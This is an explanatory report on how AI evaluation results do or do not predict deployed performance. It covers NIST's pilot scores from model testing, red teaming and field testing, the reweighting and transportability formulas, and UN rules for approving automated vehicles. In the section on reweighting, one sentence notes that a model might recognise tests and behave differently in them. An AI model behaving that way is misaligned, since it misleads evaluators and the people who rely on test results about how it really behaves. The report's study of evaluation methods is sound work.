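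NIST published example scores for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: television guide that avoids spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

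A different method gave the worst score for each of the three applications. Model testing gave the best score for the travel planner and the television guide, but the worst for the meal planner. NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because each had a different task.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST calculated the scores. Trained annotators answered questions about each conversation, such as whether the application had broken its rules. In red teaming and field testing, the testers also filled in a questionnaire. NIST converted all the answers to the same 0–10 scale, combined them into a score for each method, and used the highest of the three as the overall score.

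Taking the highest score prevents good results from one method from offsetting bad results from another, but it also allows one unreliable result to determine the overall score. If NIST had averaged the three methods, the meal planner's overall score would have been 4.16 instead of 6.30.

### Eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs

The meal planner's 6.30 came from eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4th, with variations such as a $50 budget, a nut allergy, or a preference for raw food ("the more raw, the better"). The travel planner's model test had five prompts, and the television guide's had three. In field testing, people could choose their own meal, trip or television series.

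Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the meal planner's better score in field testing. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may have struggled with automated prompts sent one at a time, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. The first can't be the main explanation, because annotators also judged the field-test conversations. They rated the risk from poor basic functionality at 9.00 in model testing but only 1.88 in field testing.

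The prompts fit the other two explanations. Several begin with phrases such as "Ok, thanks", as if continuing a conversation. If the application received them separately, it might have lacked the context to interpret them. The prompts also ask for the same two dishes in eight different ways, which few people planning dinner would do.

The methods' results also differ partly because of how NIST combined the annotators' answers. Five of the questions were the same for all three methods, so averaging only those compares the methods more directly.

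| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planner | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B: television guide | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

*Calculated from the scores for individual questions that NIST published.*

On these questions, red teaming always gave worse scores than field testing, as one would expect, because red teamers were trying to make the applications fail. The scores from model testing differed most from those of the other methods, and model testing also had the fewest prompts.

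The television guide's poor overall score in field testing depended on the users' questionnaires. Users typically rated helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction in the middle of a seven-point scale, which NIST converted to a risk score of 5.00. They gave better ratings for accuracy and for avoiding spoilers. NIST used the median of the five questionnaire scores, which was also 5.00. With the mean, the application's field-testing score would have been 3.46 instead of 4.29, slightly better than its red-teaming score of 3.55.

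The field tests were also closer to a staged exercise than to ordinary use, and NIST describes their conditions as "pseudo-real world". Only 19 field testers provided questionnaire data, compared with 51 red teamers. The field testers followed instructions to plan a meal or a trip, and reported in the questionnaire how likely they were to prepare the meal or take the trip. They did not report how it turned out, so someone could give a high rating to a recipe that would have failed.

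Greenberg and colleagues say the scores are better suited to describing applications than to ranking them, because NIST had not yet calculated the scores' uncertainty. The pilot shows that the choice of method can greatly change a result, but it had too few prompts and testers to show which method would best predict performance after release.

### When an easier test gave a similar result

The Fitbit study includes a more encouraging comparison. Breda and colleagues also collected 1,509 conversations from an online panel of the general US population, which is usually easier to arrange than a release in an app. The chatbot's top five suggestions included the reported diagnosis in 72.6% of panel cases and 77.7% of app cases. The results were close even though the two groups had considerably different mixes of illnesses.

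The two tests differed mainly in how the researchers found the participants. In both, people described their own symptoms, the chatbot listed possible diagnoses, and an automated grader compared the list with a diagnosis the person had reported. By contrast, an exam question leaves out the person who has to describe the symptoms and act on the answer, and SWE-bench's grader does not check the code quality that maintainers care about.

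Because of this similarity, the panel and app study results could both be wrong in the same way if people misreported their diagnoses or the automated grader made the same mistakes in both groups. Neither study measured whether users understood the chatbot's suggestions. The researchers used the panel to check whether their results applied beyond Fitbit users, not to predict the app study's results beforehand.

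OpenAI correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour by replaying ChatGPT conversations. The replays preserved an important part of ordinary use, the messages real users had written.

Tests with trained actors may be another useful intermediate step. Breda and colleagues cite earlier interviews with patient actors as evidence that conversational AI could take medical histories. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) later tested this with real patients who had urgent concerns at a primary care practice. AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, interviewed them by text. Its possible diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors, although AMIE had no access to the patients' records.

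A test with actors can reproduce more of a consultation than an exam question does, because the chatbot has to ask for information and respond to the answers. Like the earlier results, those from the clinic support the idea that AI can conduct a useful medical interview, but they don't show that a chatbot's score with actors predicts its score with patients. The researchers designed the clinic study to test feasibility, and they called for larger comparisons in other clinical settings.

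## From test results to deployed performance

A test result shows how one version of a system performed with particular cases and people. To predict how the system will perform after release, a developer has to work out how real use will differ from the test. Simple arithmetic can correct for some of these differences, but others require a different kind of test.

### Reweighting by type of case

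If a test gives separate results for each type of case, a developer can combine them according to how common each type is in use:

deployed performance = Σ wᵢ × aᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of type i in actual use, and aᵢ is the system's performance on that type.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives good advice on 95% of common complaints and 60% of rare ones. If 90% of patients have common complaints, the chatbot gives good advice in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% of cases. At a specialist hospital where only 60% of patients have common complaints, the same chatbot gives good advice in 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81% of cases. The correction for oversampled dangers in simulated driving also weights results by how often each kind of case occurs in real use.

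The formula assumes that the chatbot handles each type of complaint equally well in the test and in use. If the rare complaints in the test were mostly rashes and those in use are mostly heart problems, the 60% may be wrong. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) points out that the choice of subgroups determines which differences can be seen. Narrower types reduce this problem but leave fewer test cases in each. With 50 cases, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

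### When reweighting fails

If the test left out a type of case, the developer has no performance figure to put into the formula. Suppose 5% of messages are in languages that the hospital never tested, and the chatbot gives good advice on 91.5% of the others. The overall figure could be anywhere from 86.9%, if the chatbot fails on every untested message, to 91.9%, if it handles them all well. Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether a decision would be justified throughout such a range. A hospital that requires 85% could go ahead, but one that requires 90% would need to test the missing languages. The first hospital should still worry, because patients who write in those languages might get only bad advice.

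Some missing cases are hard to test. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that predicts job performance. Employers mostly see the performance of people they hired, so their records may not show how accurate the software would be for the kinds of applicants they used to reject.

Users may also change their behaviour in response to the system. Patients who come to trust the chatbot might write shorter messages or consult it about more serious complaints. The hospital can find the new mix of complaints in its logs and recalculate, but it still won't know how well the chatbot handles shorter messages.

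An update can change performance on every type of case, so the hospital has to measure performance again. It can keep its estimates of each type's share of messages if patients are still sending similar ones. Even without an update, the performance figures will be wrong if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

Reweighting also cannot predict an outcome that the test never measured. If doctors graded the chatbot's advice, the formula predicts how often the advice will be good, which may be very different from how often patients end up in the right place. Mukundan and colleagues similarly note that accurate predictions do not show that acting on them improves outcomes, because people and institutions respond to the decisions.

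### Transportability

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) formally describes which differences between populations researchers can correct for. It calls a causal effect "transportable" if researchers can work it out for a new population from an experiment on the original population and observations of the new one.

Researchers first draw a selection diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. Extra markers show where the two populations may differ. Where researchers leave out a marker, they assume that part of the process works the same way in both populations. They then use a set of rules called the do-calculus to determine whether the effect is transportable and, if it is, which measurements they need.

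In the simplest case, the populations differ only in age. The formula is then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

where y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks the new population. The expression do(x) means that researchers assigned treatment x, rather than observing who chose it.

Suppose a randomised trial finds that the chatbot raises the share of patients who choose the right care by 20 percentage points among people under 65 and by 5 points among older people. If 80% of the trial's participants were under 65, the average gain was 17 points. At a second hospital, where half the patients are under 65, the predicted gain is 12.5 points. The second hospital can calculate this from the trial's results and its own patients' ages, without running another trial.

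Correcting for a visible difference can also introduce an error. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes two populations with the same mix of ages but a different relationship between age and another variable. Suppose the chatbot helps younger patients more, and younger patients are also more likely to own a smartphone. The trial will show larger gains among smartphone owners even if the phones make no difference. If a second hospital has the same mix of ages but more smartphone owners, the trial's original average applies there without correction, and reweighting by smartphone ownership would predict too large a gain.

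The do-calculus test is sufficient and necessary for causal effects of this kind. If the rules can't produce a formula, no other analysis of the same data will recover the effect without further assumptions. But the result depends on the diagram being correct. If older patients at the second hospital have relatives who help them type and the diagram omits this, the prediction of 12.5 points may be wrong even though the calculation is correct.

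### Open-ended chat

Reweighting also requires that cases fall into types whose shares can be measured and stay fairly stable. This is a reasonable assumption for software that reads screening X-rays, but less so for a general chatbot, which accepts any message and whose replies depend on the conversation so far. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this dependence on context leaves assistants' behaviour in real use poorly understood. It turns single questions from four benchmarks into multi-turn conversations and tests nine models on them.

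*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents. Deployed agents meet cases that resemble the test, cases from different domains, and cases that users word in unexpected ways. An average test score does not directly predict performance on any of these. The paper cites an analysis of six benchmarks in which correlations between agents' rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, so the best agent on one benchmark may be a poor choice for another kind of work.

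Open-ended chat may therefore have no stable deployment distribution. Even with only 100 kinds of message, a conversation with five user messages could take 10 billion forms. Nobody could estimate the share of each, and the shares would change as people found new uses for the chatbot.

However, a developer can estimate an average without listing every type of case. A random sample of recent conversations includes these types in their natural proportions, and the estimate remains useful if next month's conversations resemble last month's. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed ChatGPT conversations suggest that conversations are often similar from month to month, because changes in what users asked were not the main cause of the largest errors. Older public conversations gave worse forecasts but still helped, which is consistent with the mix of conversations changing gradually. Sampling helps little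 before a first launch or when a product opens to a very different group of users.

### Proxies, short time spans and averages

Mondal and Bhardwaj examined 28 cases in education, health care, software and law, and described three ways benchmark results diverge from usefulness. One is "proxy displacement", which means treating something easy to measure as if it were the real goal. For example, code-generating systems score well on whether their code works, but in research the paper cites, nearly 40% of their solutions had security vulnerabilities.

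"Temporal collapse" means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. Suppose students solve 50% of problems before they use an AI tutor, 80% while using it, and 45% a month later without it. A test during use would show a gain of 30 percentage points, but the students' unaided performance fell by five points. Mondal and Bhardwaj define usefulness as the change in what a person can do, and suggest that evaluators choose the comparison based on whether they want to measure immediate help or lasting improvement.

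"Distributional concealment" means that a good average hides poor results for some people. In one case, a health-care algorithm used patients' costs to measure their medical need, so too few Black patients were enrolled for care. Mukundan and colleagues explain that spending is a poor measure of need when people have unequal access to care. The case therefore involves a bad proxy as well as a misleading average.

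Reweighting test results to match the estimated mix of users can help correct an average, but only if the test reported results for each group. It does not help if the test measured the wrong outcome or stopped too early.

Mondal and Bhardwaj report a disconnect between benchmark results and deployed performance in all 28 of their cases, so the collection shows how this can happen but not how often it does. Several of the cases, including the Epic sepsis model, involve conventional prediction software, although the paper's argument is about generative AI.

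### Making a narrower claim

None of these objections rules out a claim limited to what the evidence covers. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each claim they use to justify a decision. It states the claim, the evidence and the limits on its use. It also specifies what to do if the evidence proves inadequate, such as restricting the system's use, collecting more evidence or reconsidering past decisions.

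Their example of a well-supported claim is that software can detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and the software performed well against specialists' assessments. The separate claim that a particular clinic should base referrals or treatment on the software's results requires more evidence.

The hospital could make a similarly limited claim about its chatbot. It might have good evidence that adults who write in English about one of 20 common complaints usually choose the right care, but no reliable evidence about health questions in general. Patients will not know the limits set out in the Validity Case, however, and may send requests that fall outside them. The hospital would therefore also have to make the chatbot recognise those requests and pass them to a nurse, then test how reliably it does so.

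### What each method leaves out

The table shows which parts of the deployed system each method keeps and which it replaces. "Real" means the part is the same as in deployment at the time of the test.

| Method | Model version | Surrounding system | Inputs | Users | Outcome | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Real | Usually missing | Prepared tasks | None | Score under a fixed rule | Whether people succeed with the product |
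| Stress test | Real | Sometimes real | Altered, difficult or hostile | None, or testers | Failures found | How often those conditions occur |
| Simulated environment | Usually real | Partly or wholly modelled | Generated or replayed | Usually modelled or missing | Simulated events | Whether the simulator matches reality |
| Simulated users | Real | Often a test copy | Written by a language model | Language model | Task result or grade | Whether people would behave the same way |
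| Field trial in a mock setting | Real | Real or a close copy | Set tasks or scripted problems | People playing a role or doing set tasks | Result of the task | Whether people act the same when the need is real |
| Field trial in a real setting | Real | Real | Real | Real, but only those who take part | Real, over a limited time | Other places, later versions and long-term effects |
| Silent running | Real | Real, but with the output withheld | Real | None who act on the output | Comparison with decisions or later events | What people would do with the output |
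| Observation after deployment | Real | Real | Real | Real | Whatever the operator records | What would have happened without the system |
| Expert review | Real | Varies | Sampled, or chosen by the developer | Experts in place of users | Experts' judgement | Whether the judgement predicts results for users |

A validation method can differ from deployment even in a part that looks realistic. A developer might test the correct model through an API while the public uses a chatbot that behaves differently, as Wang and colleagues found. Updating the model also means that every earlier test used an outdated version.

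Observing a system after deployment tests it under the most realistic conditions, but it comes too late to prevent the first failures. A field trial can take place before full release, but it is slow to repeat. After an update, a developer can therefore use a benchmark to judge whether the trial's result still holds. A large fall in the score is a warning that the result may no longer hold, while a stable score is weaker evidence that it does.

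### How the UN combines methods for automated driving

The United Nations' approach to automated driving is a detailed attempt to combine these methods. The UN body responsible is the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. DGITM's *The use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French government document, describes the approach's five "pillars":

- **Simulation** covers large numbers of situations, including those too dangerous to stage.
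- **Track tests** use real vehicles under controlled conditions.
- **Road tests** expose the system to real traffic.
- **An audit** checks that the manufacturer has identified the relevant hazards and can manage safety throughout the vehicle's life. It also examines whether the other evidence covers enough situations.
- **In-service monitoring** collects data after release.

A shared library of driving situations connects these methods. Testers can run a small but representative set of situations both in simulation and on a track, correct the simulator if the results differ, and then use it to test many more. Monitoring can reveal new situations to add to the library. DGITM prefers random sampling of test conditions so that manufacturers can't tune a system to a known list, although this takes more work.

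According to DGITM, no pillar is sufficient alone, and manufacturers are meant to use them repeatedly rather than in a fixed sequence. The tests also refer to a declared operating domain, such as certain roads and weather conditions. Mukundan and colleagues recommend this kind of narrower claim, which a general chatbot usually lacks.

The forum approved rules based on this approach on June 24, 2026. Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the draft's "center of gravity". Authorities can assess whether the simulations and other tests are suitable, and can demand more tests. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

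The "global regulation" described in reports is a set of identical rules that countries approved under two agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition.

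Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not in force as of early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object, although UN News reported in June that the regulation would come into force in about a month. The regulation will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 countries) object.

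Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the version under the 1998 agreement, takes effect only through each country's own rules. China was already preparing a more detailed national regulation in January, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The US road safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until July 2027, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The European Union has had its own approval rules since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*.

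The UN rules also have gaps. A British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and that some assessment instructions don't correspond to any requirement. Japan has proposed examining whether the rules need to change for systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators may be unable to work out why such a system crashed.

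Crashes are rare, which makes monitoring difficult, so regulators are also considering earlier warning signs. The European Commission tested some of these on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for estimated time to collision. These measures could reveal a problem before many people are hurt. But a measure that identifies dangerous moments does not necessarily predict which of two fleets will have more crashes, so regulators would need to test that separately.

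### Choosing and ordering the methods

The sensible order of tests depends on how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much each test costs. Mukundan and colleagues argue that institutions should consider the strength of the evidence together with the severity of the consequences. Weak evidence may be enough for a meal planner, because a bad dinner does little harm and the user notices it immediately. The same evidence would not justify letting a chatbot tell people with chest pain to stay at home.

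Cheap tests usually come first because they can eliminate bad systems before anyone pays for a trial. The hospital could run exam questions and simulated patients on ten models in a day, then try the best two with volunteers. This saves money only if the cheap tests predict the results of the expensive one. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, exam scores poorly predicted how well people did with the models, so a hospital that kept only the top scorers might discard the model its patients would use best. It would be safer to use the exam only to reject models that clearly lack medical knowledge.

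The reweighting formula can help the hospital choose its next test. Suppose it knows that the chatbot gives good advice on 95% of common complaints and between 50% and 70% of rare ones, but rare complaints could make up 10% to 40% of messages. If their share is 10%, the overall result is between 90.5% and 92.5%, depending on how well the chatbot handles them. If the chatbot gives good advice on 60% of them, the overall result is between 81% and 91.5%, depending on their share. The second range is much wider, so the hospital should find out what patients ask before it pays doctors to grade hundreds more answers about rare complaints. It could do this cheaply by sorting messages that patients already send to its nurses.

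A developer can release a system to a few users early and learn from real use if harm is easy to notice and reverse, but needs to gather more of the evidence before release if harm is permanent. Being able to switch off the software does not make its effects reversible, since a stroke patient who stayed at home on its advice may already have lost the chance of treatment.

Even a careful staged release gives little evidence about rare, severe failures. If nurses checked the first 300 patients' cases and found no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, almost 500 of 50,000 patients a year would receive dangerous advice.

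The hospital could instead have a nurse read each conversation before the patient receives the advice. The nurse could usually correct a dangerous error, so the hospital could gather evidence from real patients at lower risk. The results would apply to the chatbot and nurse together, so before deciding to remove the nurse, the hospital would also need to record what the chatbot would have advised by itself.

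The hospital has to repeat some of this work after an update. If the supplier changes only the model, the cheap tests may be enough, but if it also changes the questions patients answer, the hospital would need at least a small trial with people.
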